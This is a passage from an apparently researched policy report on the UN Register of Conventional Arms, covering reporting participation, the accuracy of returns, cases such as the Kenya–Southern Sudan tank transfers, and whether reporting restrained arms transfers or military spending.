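But capacity cannot explain most of the decline. Nil reports are the easiest kind to file, yet they fell from 59 per cent of returns in 2000–2003 to only 10 per cent for 2020. The 2022 experts also suggested that many governments no longer saw any link between the Register and their own priorities, such as fighting terrorism or organized crime. That seems the better explanation. A lack of staff also does not explain why 20 of the 64 treaty members that had reported on 2021 by mid-October 2022 kept their reports private, since they had already collected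 the figures. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026) describes a "consistent trend" towards private reporting under the treaty.

Official figures also give outsiders something to question, because a minister can dismiss a newspaper's estimate but not a number the ministry itself sent to the UN. Peru reported in the first year that its navy had imported four armoured carriers from South Africa, which was then under a UN arms embargo. The first returns also listed significantly more transfers than the main independent trackers had found, especially of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles. Chalmers and Greene therefore rated the new information more highly than Laurance and colleagues did.

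The best-known case began in 2008, when pirates seized a ship carrying new military equipment from Ukraine to Kenya. Shortly before, Ukraine had reported sending Kenya tanks, artillery and small arms in 2007. Journalists and arms specialists working with the UN established that at least some of the weapons had gone on to South Sudan. According to Holtom and colleagues, governments used Ukraine's return in confidential talks, and its publication made a public debate about Kenya's role possible. This is the process that defenders of reporting describe, in which someone notices a reported figure and asks about it. But the return had not drawn attention to the deal before the hijacking, and Holtom and colleagues do not say that the debate led anyone to cancel a later delivery.

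### How a habit becomes a norm

Reporting grew more detailed in the 1990s although no rule required it. In the Register's first year, 13 of the states that reported transfers left out the types of weapon involved. For 1997 only four did. France began naming types in its 1996 return, Britain a year later and the United States a year after that. Chalmers and Greene attribute this to governments growing more comfortable with publication and setting one another an example, which the defenders' theory predicts. They also mention pressure from parliaments and the spread of democracy, so the change cannot be attributed to the Register alone.

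The Register also changed, though slowly. In 1997 a proposal to lower the artillery threshold from 100 to 75 mm, which would have covered most of the guns in Africa, failed because some experts tied it to the dispute over weapons of mass destruction. The 2003 group agreed to it and added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which is evidence that the regime could reform itself.

Later agreements borrowed from the Register. Since 1998 the OSCE states have used its categories to exchange yearly reports on their arms trade. An Inter-American convention, in force since 2002, obliges its members to report transfers in the same seven categories, and the Arms Trade Treaty draws on them too. The United Nations (2016) expert group called the Register a "point of reference and inspiration" for such agreements. Having a ready-made list plausibly saved negotiators a good deal of argument. The Register's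 drafters had themselves based the categories on experience with the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

The expert groups' praise deserves some skepticism because their members are officials of the governments whose reporting they review. Chalmers and Greene, academics at Bradford University, were more cautious. They called the norm of openness "still weak and contested", and their advice after China left the Register over Taiwan illustrates that weakness. They recommended that the United States leave its deliveries to Taiwan out of the Register and publish them elsewhere if nothing else would bring China back. They admitted that this seemed contrary to the Register's aims, since the Taiwan Strait was one of the places where war was most likely.

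### How much of the exporters' openness the Register explains

In 2022 UNIDIR reported that all 20 of the largest arms exporters of the previous decade had published data on their exports, through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty. Only a handful had done so 30 years earlier. SIPRI estimates that these states account for 98 per cent of the trade.

The timing suggests that the Register itself made states more open. All 14 of the largest exporters at the time reported on 1992, its first year. As far as Chalmers and Greene knew, no country had ever before published the yearly number of weapons it imported or exported. This jump was too sudden to come from a gradual change in attitudes, but a UN request with a standard form and a deadline can explain it. The selection effect cannot explain much of it either, because all of these exporters reported, whether or not they were inclined to restraint.

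The Register probably deserves most of the credit for starting official publication, but a smaller and uncertain share for keeping it going. Holtom and colleagues write that many large exporters report because national laws or regulations require it. EU members must also report their arms exports to one another every year. Most European exporters would probably keep publishing if the UN closed the Register. The Register may have influenced some of the national rules, but Chalmers and Greene do not trace any particular law to it.

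Publishing a report is also a low bar. Of the 20 largest exporters of 1992–2021, half reported in at least 27 of the 30 years, and the other half missed at least four. Russia's entry for 2021 lists 12 combat aircraft exported to Vietnam but not their type.

### What the defenders do not claim

The more careful defenders of openness promise little. In 1994 Chalmers and Greene wrote that the Register does not directly limit anyone's military activities, and that people hoped openness would lead to restraint. They thought the Register had survived partly because its aims were modest. Kervers says it is not meant to curb the arms trade directly. In his account, openness builds confidence, confidence brings stability, and states "might" then see that they could be safe with fewer weapons. Lindley writes that openness "falls short of being an elixir of peace".

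Wezeman's finding that the Register had stopped no build-up is strong evidence against the founding resolution and UNODA's bolder claims, but weak evidence against the defenders' more cautious claims. Those are hard to refute, because a hope of later restraint is compatible with any level of arms purchases today.

The claim that reporting builds habits of openness is easier to check. In 1999 Chalmers and Greene judged that the Register had many characteristics of a mature regime, with about 80 states reporting routinely. The 2016 expert group, despite its praise, expressed serious concern that reporting had been falling since 2008.

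## Which states report, and which do not

In each of the Register's first eight years, between 84 and 99 states, about half the UN's members, sent in returns, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.N. Arms Register Helps Advance Regional Transparency* (2004). Participation peaked at 124 returns for transfers made in 2001, according to Siemon Wezeman's *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019). It held up for another five years and then fell by more than half, as Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar's *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (2020) also shows. The newest figures, from August 2026, are in Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026), a presentation by the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat, which also tracks returns to the Register.

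| Year of the transfers | States reporting | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 84–99 a year | U.S. State Department |
| 2001 | 124 | Wezeman |
| 2002–2006 | 113–123 a year | Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar |
| 2013 | 62 | Wezeman |
| 2014 | 56 | Wezeman |
| 2015 | 55 | Wezeman |
| 2016 | 45 | Wezeman |
| 2017 | 48 | Wezeman |
| 2021 | 65 | Nijs |
| 2022 | 79 | Nijs |
| 2023 | 72 | Nijs |
| 2024 | 76 | Nijs |
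| 2025 | 72 | Nijs |

The collapse and recovery in the table are both smaller than they look, because the counts were made at different times and from different records. Wezeman counted 48 returns for 2017 that had arrived by March 2019. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar searched the UN's website in mid-2020 and found 52. UNODA counted 60, perhaps because it included rolling nil reports, which it adds to the total without naming the states. The share of UN members that reported on 2017 therefore ranges from a quarter to nearly a third, depending on the count.

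Late returns also raise the totals for years. In August 2022, UNIDIR counted 40 returns for 2021, and the total has since grown to 65. For transfers made in 2023, UNODA's yearbook gave 65 returns, UNODA's request to governments in February 2026 gave 71, and Nijs gives 72.

Part of the recovery comes from the option to reuse an Arms Trade Treaty report for the Register. Treaty members used it for 31 of their reports on 2021 and 41 of those on 2025. If seven in every 18 of these were new returns, as Holtom and colleagues found among the first users, the option supplied about 16 of the 72 returns for 2025. Without it the total would be about 56, almost the same as ten years earlier. This rough estimate suggests that governments have found reporting easier, not that they have become keener to report.

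Most of the states that stopped reporting after the peak had no weapons transfers to declare. Nil reports made up about 59 per cent of returns in the peak years, which would be about 73 of the 124 returns for 2001. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar put the share at 23 per cent by 2014, or about 13 of 56 returns. On these figures, about 60 of the 68 returns the Register lost were nil reports, so the loss of information about the arms trade was small at first.

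In the mid-2010s, returns from large traders began to go missing too. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found no returns on the UN's website from the United States or China for 2018, from France for 2016 or 2018, or from Pakistan for any year from 2016 to 2018. They thought some of these governments might have reported but the UN had not put their returns online.

### Sellers report and most buyers do not

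Three-quarters of the returns for 2017 came from Europe. The regions in this table are SIPRI's.

| Region | UN members | Reported on 2013 | Reported on 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 47 | 41 | 36 |
| Asia | 28 | 7 | 5 |
| Americas | 35 | 9 | 4 |
| Africa | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle East | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Oceania | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 193 | 62 | 48 |

Reporting was less lopsided in 2003, when 16 African states and 24 of the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean submitted returns. Reporting from Africa and the Middle East, where wars and tension between states are common, has been low since the Register began and has fallen further.

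Sellers and buyers differ just as sharply. Wezeman found that all of the ten largest arms exporters of 2013–17 except Israel had reported on 2017. Of the ten largest importers, only India, China and Australia had reported. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria, Iraq, Pakistan and Vietnam had not. The ten importers bought 52 per cent of the world's traded major arms, including 20 per cent bought by the three that reported.

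Even so, UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume. Wezeman thinks this is right, even for years when few states reported. Coverage can be this high because a transfer appears in the Register if either party declares it, and a handful of countries do most of the selling. The nine large exporters that reported on 2017 accounted for 86 per cent of world exports over the five years. Another 20 exporters also listed sales, and buyers' reports added a little more.

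Buyers reported little of the trade themselves. The 29 exporters named 86 countries as customers, and 53 of those submitted no return. These 53 accounted for 153 of the 306 entries in the exporters' returns, and for those deliveries the seller's entry is the only official one in the Register. Wezeman judges that the buyers' returns alone would cover substantially less than half of the trade.

The 90 per cent figure depends on a few governments, so the absence of one large exporter would matter more than that of fifty small states. It also covers only complete weapons that cross a border. UNIDIR points out that many states now assemble foreign designs at home under licence, and governments do not report this as a transfer. States can use the Register to report weapons procured from their own factories, but only four had done so for 2021 when UNIDIR counted.

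Sellers should be more willing to report than buyers, because a seller's return mostly discloses what is in somebody else's arsenal, while a buyer's discloses its own. In a United Nations transcript of a General Assembly committee debate, for example, Russia's delegate describes the Register as one of the "key mechanisms for transparency", while expressing scepticism about widening its scope. Russia reported its 2017 exports, though with gaps. It has been less forthcoming with the spending return, which would show what it spends on its own forces.

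### Who reports military spending

The UN's yearly documents on the spending return list 64 reports in 2023, 57 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. As with the Register, the totals change when late returns come in, and UN offices sometimes give different figures. UNODA now gives 58 for 2024 and 66 for 2025. About a third of UN members report their spending, slightly fewer than report to the Register.

The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) names the 62 governments that reported. Germany, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Australia are on the list. The United States, China, Russia, India and Britain are not, so France is the only permanent member of the Security Council listed. Four more returns came in after the list closed, so one of the absent states may have reported late.

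Missing countries matter far more here than in the Register, because no other state can report their spending for them. The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51 per cent of world military spending in 2025, and the United States alone for about a third, according to European Pravda's *SIPRI ranks the world's top military spenders* (2026). UN returns that leave out all three can therefore cover at most 49 per cent of the total. SIPRI's estimates are the better source for world military spending.

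Africa is almost absent as well. Its only return on the 2025 list was a nil report from Liberia, although Liberia has an army. Kuwait, which has an army and an air force, also sent a nil report. Of the other returns, 23 used the standardized form, 23 used the simplified form, seven gave a single figure, and Qatar used its own format.

It may soon be harder to see which states have not reported. In its 2025 request to governments, *National submissions to the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures (MilEx)*, UNODA promised to publish the returns in both an annual report by the Secretary-General and an online database. The 2026 request mentions only the database, as part of a drive to streamline the UN's reports, and the same applies to the Register. The General Assembly still asks the Secretary-General to send governments a yearly note on which spending reports have come in.

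Relying on a database can mean missing returns that states submitted. When the UN closed its old Register database in 2019, Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that some of its returns were missing from the new one. The Secretary-General's report included 2017 returns from Belarus, Greece and Italy, but neither database did.

### Why governments stay silent

Secrecy does not explain most of the non-reporting, because many governments that do not report to the UN publish the same information elsewhere. It probably does explain non-reporting by large importers such as Saudi Arabia and Iraq, which have more to lose from publishing their purchases than Portugal does.

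Few states reported to all the arms transparency systems that asked them to. The Arms Trade Treaty and the Register ask for nearly identical data on major weapons, but Wezeman found 18 states that had reported to the treaty's secretariat for 2017 and not to the Register. Only four treaty reports for that year were private, so at least 14 of the 18 had let the secretariat publish figures that they never sent to the Register. Seven states reported to the OSCE's yearly exchange on arms transfers but not to the Register, and nine others did the reverse. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that 74 or 75 states reported to at least one of the three systems each year from 2016 to 2018.

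This is even clearer for military spending. SIPRI found official military budgets for 152 states, but more than 80 of them do not report the figures to the UN, even though it would accept a single number. One of them is the United States, which publishes more about its defence budget than almost any other country.

Governments that do not report tend to blame a lack of staff. Nicolin, Holtom and García García (2025), in *Insights from Reporting on Conventional Arms Control*, found limited capacity, poor cooperation between ministries and a lack of political will among states in four other arms agreements. Low-income states do report least. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found Register returns from no more than a tenth of them in any year from 2013 to 2018, and from none in three of those years.

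Yet many of the same states wrote another report for the UN in the same period. Under the UN's Programme of Action on small arms, governments report on their laws and on what they do to stop illicit trafficking. The share of low-income states doing so rose from 30 per cent in 2014 to 53 per cent in 2018. This report may be easier to compile because it doesn't require a count of tanks. It also lets governments say what help they need from donors, an incentive for poor states that the Register does not offer.

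There is similar evidence from the Americas. From 1996 the Organization of American States asked its members to send it copies of their submissions to the Register. Eight did so for 2010, four for 2011, two for 2012 and none for any later year. Nine states in the region reported to the UN on 2013, so they had already done the work and only had to forward it. A shortage of staff is a poor explanation for that. Nicolin and colleagues give a better one, writing that the benefits of reporting are often unclear and that few people use the reports.

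Arab states have complained that the Register leaves out weapons of mass destruction. If that were the main reason they did not report to it, they should have been more willing to report their military spending, because the standardized spending form has a column for strategic forces and a line for nuclear warheads and bombs. But Lebanon, Qatar and Kuwait are the only Arab states on the 2025 list of spending reports, and Kuwait's was a nil report. The objection may well have been sincere, and it did hold up the Register's expansion, but meeting it would probably not have brought in many more returns. It also cannot explain much of the fall in total returns after 2006, because reporting from the Middle East had been low from the start.

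China's protest over Taiwan accounts for one missing return a year, though several of China's neighbours had good reason to want that return. China had resumed reporting by the time returns for 2017 were due, but it filed late. It is also missing from the 2025 spending list, where the Taiwan entries are not at issue. One year's absence does not show that the protest was a pretext, but it suggests that settling a dispute over one regime will not necessarily bring a government into the other.

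UNODA says that 175 states have reported to the Register at least once, which leaves only 18 UN members that never have. So of the roughly 121 states that have not reported for 2025, about a hundred have reported before and either stopped or report only occasionally. This weakens the defenders' idea that yearly reporting becomes a habit. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 24 states were reporting in 2003, ten years after the first returns, and most had stopped by 2013. Reporting lasted best in Europe and among the large exporters, where other rules also call for publication.

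The pattern favours the sceptics, although most of the missing returns would have contained nothing that anyone needed to hide. Governments stopped sending them because nothing happened whether they reported or not. Some of the biggest buyers and spenders do apparently hide what matters, as the sceptics expect. The sceptics have a stronger case in the places where reassurance would matter most. Only one state in the Middle East reported to the Register for 2017.

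## How accurate and complete the reports are

SIPRI researchers have checked several years of Register returns by comparing the seller's report of each deal with the buyer's. They have also compared the returns with their own arms trade database, which they compile from public sources.

### Comparing the seller's return with the buyer's

Laurance and colleagues did the first cross-check, on transfers made in 1992, in three steps:

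1. They counted each entry on the exporters' forms as one transfer, which gave 159.
2. They added the entries on importers' forms that no exporter had listed. There were 33, which brought the total to 192.
3. For each transfer they looked for the other party's entry and compared the numbers. They accepted a difference of up to 15 per cent, so the 26 artillery pieces that France reported sending to Singapore matched the 24 that Singapore reported receiving.

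| Result for 1992 | Transfers | Share | Weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides agreed | 51 | 27% | 8,935 | 12% |
| Both reported, with different numbers | 17 | 9% | 2,985 | 4% |
| One side sent a return but left the transfer out | 73 | 38% | 7,527 | 10% |
| One side sent no return at all | 51 | 27% | 53,768 | 73% |
| Total | 192 | | 73,215 | |

Agreement between exporters and importers looks much worse when counted by weapons than by transfers because of a single sale. Brazil reported sending 50,328 rockets to Saudi Arabia, which filed no return. The Register counts a rocket as one item, just as it does a warship, so this sale made up 69 per cent of all the weapons reported that year. Without the sale, exporters and importers agreed on 39 per cent of the weapons, and if Saudi Arabia had reported it, they would have agreed on 81 per cent. The count by transfers is the better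 guide to how well other states' reports matched, because one government's return could move the count by weapons from 12 to 81 per cent.

Later reporting rounds were no better. For 2014, SIPRI (2015) found 50 cases in which buyer and seller had both sent returns. Five matched exactly, six had different numbers, and in 39 only one side reported the transfer. More returns arrived after this count.

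Exporters filled in 306 lines for 2017. Wezeman excluded 78 that did not belong in the Register, 141 that had no buyer's return to compare with, and six from Italy that named no recipient. Of the remaining 81 lines, 20 matched the buyer's return, counting differences of up to 25 per cent as matches.

| Year of the transfers | Cases with returns from both sides | Matches | Share | Difference allowed |
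|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 141 transfers | 51 | 36% | 15% |
| 2014 | 50 cases | 5 | 10% | none |
| 2017 | 81 export lines | 20 | 25% | 25% |

The three studies counted differently, so their shares are only roughly comparable. Still, the match rate was lower for 2017 than for the first year, despite 25 years of practice and the most generous allowance of the three studies.

### Honest reasons for a mismatch

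Many mismatches have innocent causes, and one of the most common is that the two countries date the transfer differently. Germany reported exporting a submarine to South Korea in 1992 because the two sides had signed the papers that year. South Korea did not report the submarine for 1992 because it was still on sea trials in European waters under German colours and did not join the South Korean navy until January 1993. Both governments were right by their own rules, since the UN had never defined when a transfer takes place.

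Unclear definitions also make the reports inconsistent or incomplete. The United States left out weapons it had leased to other countries, though the importers often reported them. Switzerland sent training aircraft to Thailand in 1992, and Brazil sent some to Colombia. None of the four governments reported them, though these aircraft can carry weapons and the Register's definition arguably covers them. Laurance and colleagues thought such aircraft were no great threat to neighbouring countries, but noted that Iraq, Guatemala and Myanmar had used similar Swiss models extensively as armed aircraft, mainly against insurgents.

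Some governments base their export figures on licences rather than deliveries. Britain reported eight Typhoon combat aircraft for Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported 11. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average calculated from multi-year export licences. Holtom (2008), in *Transparency in Transfers of Small Arms and Light Weapons*, learned from a questionnaire that at least six states relied only on licences for their export figures in the small-arms returns for 2003–2006. Only Germany had mentioned this in its return, so readers could not tell that the other five were reporting licences rather than deliveries.

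Laurance and colleagues also considered whether states had cheated and found no evidence that they had. They could explain every discrepancy between the returns and SIPRI's records in some other way. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because some of those explanations may be wrong, and any deal that both governments kept out of the press would also have been missing from SIPRI's records.

The pattern of the mismatches suggests poor record-keeping rather than deception. In nearly every mismatch, the seller was the United States and the buyer was a friendly country. Greece, for example, reported 347 tanks where the United States reported 492, and neither had an obvious reason to misreport the number. The two agreed exactly on 72 howitzers that changed hands because of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, probably because the treaty already required both to keep count.

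The low match rate suggests that buyers and sellers were not agreeing on their figures beforehand. If they began to do so, more returns would match, but a match would no longer be evidence that the figures were accurate. Laurance and colleagues warned of this in 1993.

### What governments leave out

Omissions are harder to excuse when the government plainly had the information. SIPRI found that the United States left out two missile-armed ships for Egypt, 12 F-16 fighters for Oman and five P-8I maritime patrol aircraft for India, although it did list the missiles for the P-8Is. The United States also reported delivering 20 F-16s to Egypt in 2013, when it had delivered only eight before suspending most military aid. In 2017 it omitted 18 Apache attack helicopters for South Korea, although it had reported the first 18 from the same order a year earlier.

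This looks like carelessness rather than concealment, because the US government or the manufacturers had announced the missing deliveries elsewhere. Much the same is true of Russia's 2017 return, which omitted deliveries to Egypt of up to 15 MiG-29M fighters and up to 15 attack helicopters, although the Russian president's office had reported them.

Britain's returns come closer to selective disclosure, in which a state reports some facts but leaves out those that matter most. Only two of its 35 export entries for 2014 were significant exports to military users. Most of the rest were decommissioned ships bound for scrap, and aircraft and vehicles from the 1940s and 1950s for museums and collectors.

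Up to that point, Britain had never reported any Storm Shadow cruise missiles for Saudi Arabia, although they clearly fall within the Register's categories and BAE Systems openly said it was delivering them. It also left out three frigates for Oman over two years. Officials usually labelled the museum pieces as such, and nothing suggests they added them to distract readers. But a reader who judged the return by its length and detail would have thought Britain very open.

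Many governments are reluctant to report missile transfers. In their returns for 2017, China entered its missile exports to Pakistan as "Not declared", and Sweden entered its missile transfers as "Classified". Australia withheld the number of missiles it had bought from the United States, but the United States reported four in its own return. Wezeman argues that governments withhold these numbers because missiles are ammunition, and a country's stock of ammunition reveals more about how well it could fight than its number of launchers does. This fits the sceptics' prediction that governments will report what rivals can see anyway, such as frigates, and withhold what would change rivals' plans, such as the number of missiles in a bunker.

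India's omissions were mostly within the rules. For 2014 it left out the many Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft that it had assembled from kits or built under licence, which count as national production. SIPRI's database does include licensed production. India gave useful detail about the weapons it bought ready-made.

Qatar's return for 2013 contained no figures, only a statement that the country was working to reduce its arms imports and did not want more weapons than it needed. In 2013 and 2014 Qatar announced arms purchases far larger than any it had made before.

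### The tanks that went to Southern Sudan

Ukraine's return for 2007 listed 77 T-72 tanks for Kenya, but Kenya reported importing nothing. According to Sunday Nation's *Report reveals arms imports*, Kenya filed its nil report on 26 September 2008, the day pirates seized the *Faina* with 33 more tanks on board. Journalists took up Ukraine's return after the hijacking. Anyone comparing the two returns could see that something was wrong but could not tell what it was.

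Neither Ukraine nor Kenya named the tanks' true destination. The UN asks exporters to name the final importer, and Ukraine named Kenya. But according to SIPRI's *Arms Flows to Sub-Saharan Africa*, by late 2010 there was strong evidence that Kenya, with the full knowledge of its top leaders, had passed most or all of the tanks to the army of Southern Sudan, then an autonomous region.

Ukraine named Kenya again in its return for 2008, as the buyer of 33 tanks, according to *Azerbaijan purchased 32 APC-70 from Ukraine* (2009), a short news item. A US cable quoted in Capital FM's *How US raised storm over Sudan tankers* shows that American officials had told Ukraine in July 2008 that Kenya was buying the next shipment for Southern Sudan. Ukraine replied that it had an end-user certificate from Kenya, a document in which a government confirms that weapons are for its own use. Ukraine's returns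 therefore matched paperwork that wrongly identified Kenya as the end user.

Kenya's government told the public that the tanks were for the Kenyan army, which contradicted its nil report. The nil report was defensible if the tanks were only passing through, but then the public statement was false. A spokesman promised that any purchases would appear in the next year's return, but Kenya did not report for 2008 or 2009. A parliamentary committee concluded in November 2009 that it could not establish who owned the 33 tanks, and blamed government secrecy.

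If Kenya had confirmed the 77 tanks, the two returns would have matched, but both would have listed the wrong destination. Other sources revealed where the tanks went. Another US cable, in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes a shipment that Kenya publicly "seized" in February 2008 and later let through to Sudan. *Jane's Defence Weekly* used satellite images to follow tanks north from the port of Mombasa, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

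Mismatches of this kind were normal in sub-Saharan Africa. Exporters reported delivering 296 tanks to the region in 2005–2009, and no recipient reported any of them. SIPRI could compare the exporter's and importer's returns in 30 cases. The importer reported no imports in 16 of these and gave figures that differed from the exporter's in another seven.

### Accurate figures that mislead

A correct return can still give the wrong impression, as with the Turkish and Greek tank imports of the early 1990s. Turkey reported importing 966 tanks, but its fleet grew by only 497. (Wezeman gives 487, a subtraction error.) If the published fleet counts are right, at least 469 tanks must have left Turkey's fleet, and at least 1,041 must have left Greece's, which shrank by 144 despite its imports.

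The tanks were imported under a publicly known arrangement in the 1990 treaty, which let NATO countries with too many tanks pass some on to allies that agreed to destroy older equipment in return. But the import figures did not show this, and checking them against exporters' reports would not have helped. An American or German return confirming every tank would only have made the apparent build-up more convincing. OSCE states avoid this problem among themselves by exchanging yearly figures for equipment received, removed and still held.

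### Spending returns against outside estimates

The usual way to check a state's military spending report is to compare it with an outside estimate, such as SIPRI's. SIPRI tries to count all money spent on the armed forces, including soldiers' pensions, military research and paramilitary units trained for combat, whichever ministry pays.

China reported military spending of 1,043 billion yuan to the UN for 2017, according to *China’s 2019 Defence White Paper* (2019), an analysis of a Chinese policy document. This matched the total in China's published statistics, and was 20 billion yuan more than the finance ministry's figure because it included spending on the militia and some other items. The report to the UN was therefore faithful to the official budget, but had the same gaps.

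Those gaps are large. For 2019 the official budget was about 1.2 trillion yuan, but Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China’s Military Expenditure*, put the true figure at 1.66 trillion, or about 38 per cent more. Most of the difference is off-budget spending, which the state pays for under headings other than national defence. It includes:

- the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force;
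- payments to retired and demobilized soldiers;
- some military construction;
- additional military research and development;
- the military activities of the coast guard.

If the gap was proportionally the same in 2017, China's UN return left out roughly 400 billion yuan.

China discloses much of this spending. It publishes its spending on the People's Armed Police separately, and SIPRI draws on official Chinese budget documents for its estimate. Other items are closer to guesswork, and Tian and Su call their figure for research highly uncertain. SIPRI's previous method put the 2019 total 142 billion yuan higher, so the change of method removed about a quarter of the apparent gap. Some spending that was off-budget in the 1990s has probably moved into the official budget since.

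Other outside estimates vary even more. The Lowy Institute lists recent figures of about $235 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, $318 billion from SIPRI and $330–450 billion from the Pentagon, along with $700 billion, a number that has circulated in the US Senate. China's official budget for 2023 was $220 billion. The estimates are for slightly different years, but all are higher. It is therefore safe to say that China's returns are too low by SIPRI's definition, but the estimates vary too much to show by how much.

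Open governments also produce more than one total for military spending. Britain's defence ministry gave its 2019 budget as £38 billion but reported £46.5 billion to NATO, 22 per cent more. Transform Defence's *Reassessing SIPRI’s military expenditure estimate for the United Kingdom* (2021) calls the reason for the difference opaque. Neither figure was a UN return, but an official filling in the UN's single-figure form could have entered either in good faith. A gap between a return and an outside estimate is therefore weak evidence of deceit.

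### What outside data made visible

Cross-checking cannot reveal a transfer that neither side reports, but public sources sometimes can. Russia announced in 2017 that it was delivering at least four modernized T-72 tanks to Belarus, which used them in an exercise a few months later. Neither country reported them to the Register or to the OSCE. India and the United States both left out the P-8I aircraft. SIPRI found these omissions through press reports and official statements. Its database also covers buyers that do not report, such as Saudi Arabia, which it places among the five largest arms importers of 2021–25 (Francis 2026, *Nigeria Remains Sub-Saharan Africa’s Top Arms Importer, as Morocco Leads the Continent*).

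The returns also listed weapons that SIPRI had missed. For 1992 they listed 1,676 large artillery pieces where SIPRI had found 564, and 1,625 armoured vehicles where SIPRI had found 618. SIPRI found more combat aircraft (447 against 270) and attack helicopters (63 against 40). Artillery and armoured vehicles are hard to track from public sources. As recently as 2017, France's return gave previously unpublished numbers for some of the more than 600 armoured vehicles it had sent to nine countries. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman, 2020) concludes that national and international reports together could provide a basis for stronger independent monitoring.

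But SIPRI's figures are not a fully independent check on the UN returns. SIPRI takes a government's spending figures as accurate until it has convincing evidence otherwise, and UN returns are one of its sources. If a return agrees with SIPRI's figure, both may have come from the same ministry.

The check is also weakest where governments are most secretive. Viet Nam made its defence budget a state secret in 2012, and SIPRI then had to rely on media reports. SIPRI has found no figures for Turkmenistan since 2000. Even in Britain's case, BAE Systems confirmed that it was delivering Storm Shadow missiles to Saudi Arabia but did not say how many, so outsiders knew Britain's returns were incomplete but could not supply the missing number.

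## Whether arms transfers and military spending changed after reporting began

Independent researchers have tracked the arms trade and military spending for decades, so we can compare the Register's main goals with what happened after states began reporting.

### World arms transfers since 1992

The arms trade shrank in the 1990s, reached its low point in the early 2000s and has grown since. The volume of major arms transferred in 2021–25 was the highest for any five-year period since the end of the Cold War, according to SIPRI's *International arms transfers*. It was 9.2 per cent higher than in 2016–20 (George, Djokic and colleagues, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, 2026).

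For much of this time, returns to the Register moved in the opposite direction to the arms trade, peaking when the trade was near its lowest. This is weak evidence that reporting reduced the trade, because most of the returns that later disappeared were nil reports from states that had no trade to cut. When returns recovered after 2016, the trade grew too.

The 1990s fall in arms transfers began before the Register existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Hope for Arms Trade Restraint* (1992) reports that developing countries were already buying fewer weapons in 1988–89, because the Iran–Iraq war had ended, the Soviet Union was subsidizing fewer purchases and many buyers had all they needed. Grimmett (1993), an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, adds in *Conventional Arms Transfers in the Post-Cold War Era* that Moscow stopped giving free weapons to most of its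 clients, an embargo shut Iraq out of the market from August 1990, and many poorer countries had neither cash nor credit. Sellers showed no restraint, competing harder for foreign orders as they lost orders at home.

The slump may have helped create the Register. Carneiro cites Stephanie Neuman, a scholar of the arms trade, who argued in 1993 that falling orders had weakened arms manufacturers, so governments could support export controls with little political risk.

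Reporting also does not explain where the arms trade has recently grown or shrunk. This table shows Wezeman's count of returns for 2017 alongside figures from George and colleagues on arms imports and from SIPRI on military spending.

| Region | States that reported on 2017 | Arms imports, 2016–20 to 2021–25 | Military spending, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 36 of 47 | +210% | +14% |
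| Asia and Oceania | 6 of 42 | −20% | +8.1% |
| Americas | 4 of 35 | +12% | −6.6% |
| Middle East | 1 of 15 | −13% | almost unchanged |
| Africa | 1 of 54 | −41% | +8.5% |

Europe, the region that reports most, has rearmed fastest. The main reason is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine received much of the additional equipment, but the 29 European members of NATO also increased their arms imports by 143 per cent. Reporting did not cause this increase, but a quarter of a century of regular reporting did not restrain European governments once they felt threatened.

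Some of the falls elsewhere are not signs of restraint either. China's imports dropped by 72 per cent as it built more of its own weapons, and this drop accounts for much of the fall in Asia. Algeria's imports dropped by 78 per cent, but George and colleagues think their estimate of those imports may be too low because Algeria is often secretive about its purchases.

The Register is least informative about illicit trafficking because it contains only what governments choose to declare. In Sudan's civil war, which began in 2023, the Rapid Support Forces, who are fighting the army, received four artillery pieces and at least one air defence system. SIPRI could not identify the suppliers.

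### The talks on restraint in arms sales

In 1991 the main arms exporters also tried to restrain the trade directly. The five permanent members of the Security Council made about 85 per cent of all arms sales at the time. In May, US President George H. W. Bush called on them to agree on guidelines for sales to the Middle East. When they met in Paris in July, they agreed to draft guidelines and to support Britain's proposal for a UN register, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of the British parliament.

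They adopted the guidelines in London in October. Each government was to consider whether a sale met the buyer's legitimate need for self-defence, would raise tension, or would bring destabilizing weapons into a region. The five also promised to tell one another about transfers to the Middle East of roughly the same kinds of weapons as the Register covers. In November a British minister told the House of Lords that he had no reason to doubt that all five meant to observe the spirit of these agreements (Hansard, 1991).

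The guidelines permitted almost any transfer. US officials testified that none of the roughly $26 billion in arms the United States had sold to the region since the Gulf War would have violated them. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for limits on the trade, called the guidelines nearly meaningless.

The five did not keep their promise to notify one another because they could not agree on when to do it. China wanted to give notice when it delivered the weapons, while other proposals called for earlier notice, such as when the parties agreed on a sale. A government that learns of a sale only on delivery has no time to object, so notice at that point cannot restrain anyone. The five discussed the question in February 1992 and again in Washington in May, but did not settle it. A British minister had said the May meeting would cover "mechanisms for confidential consultations",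 according to Hansard (1992).

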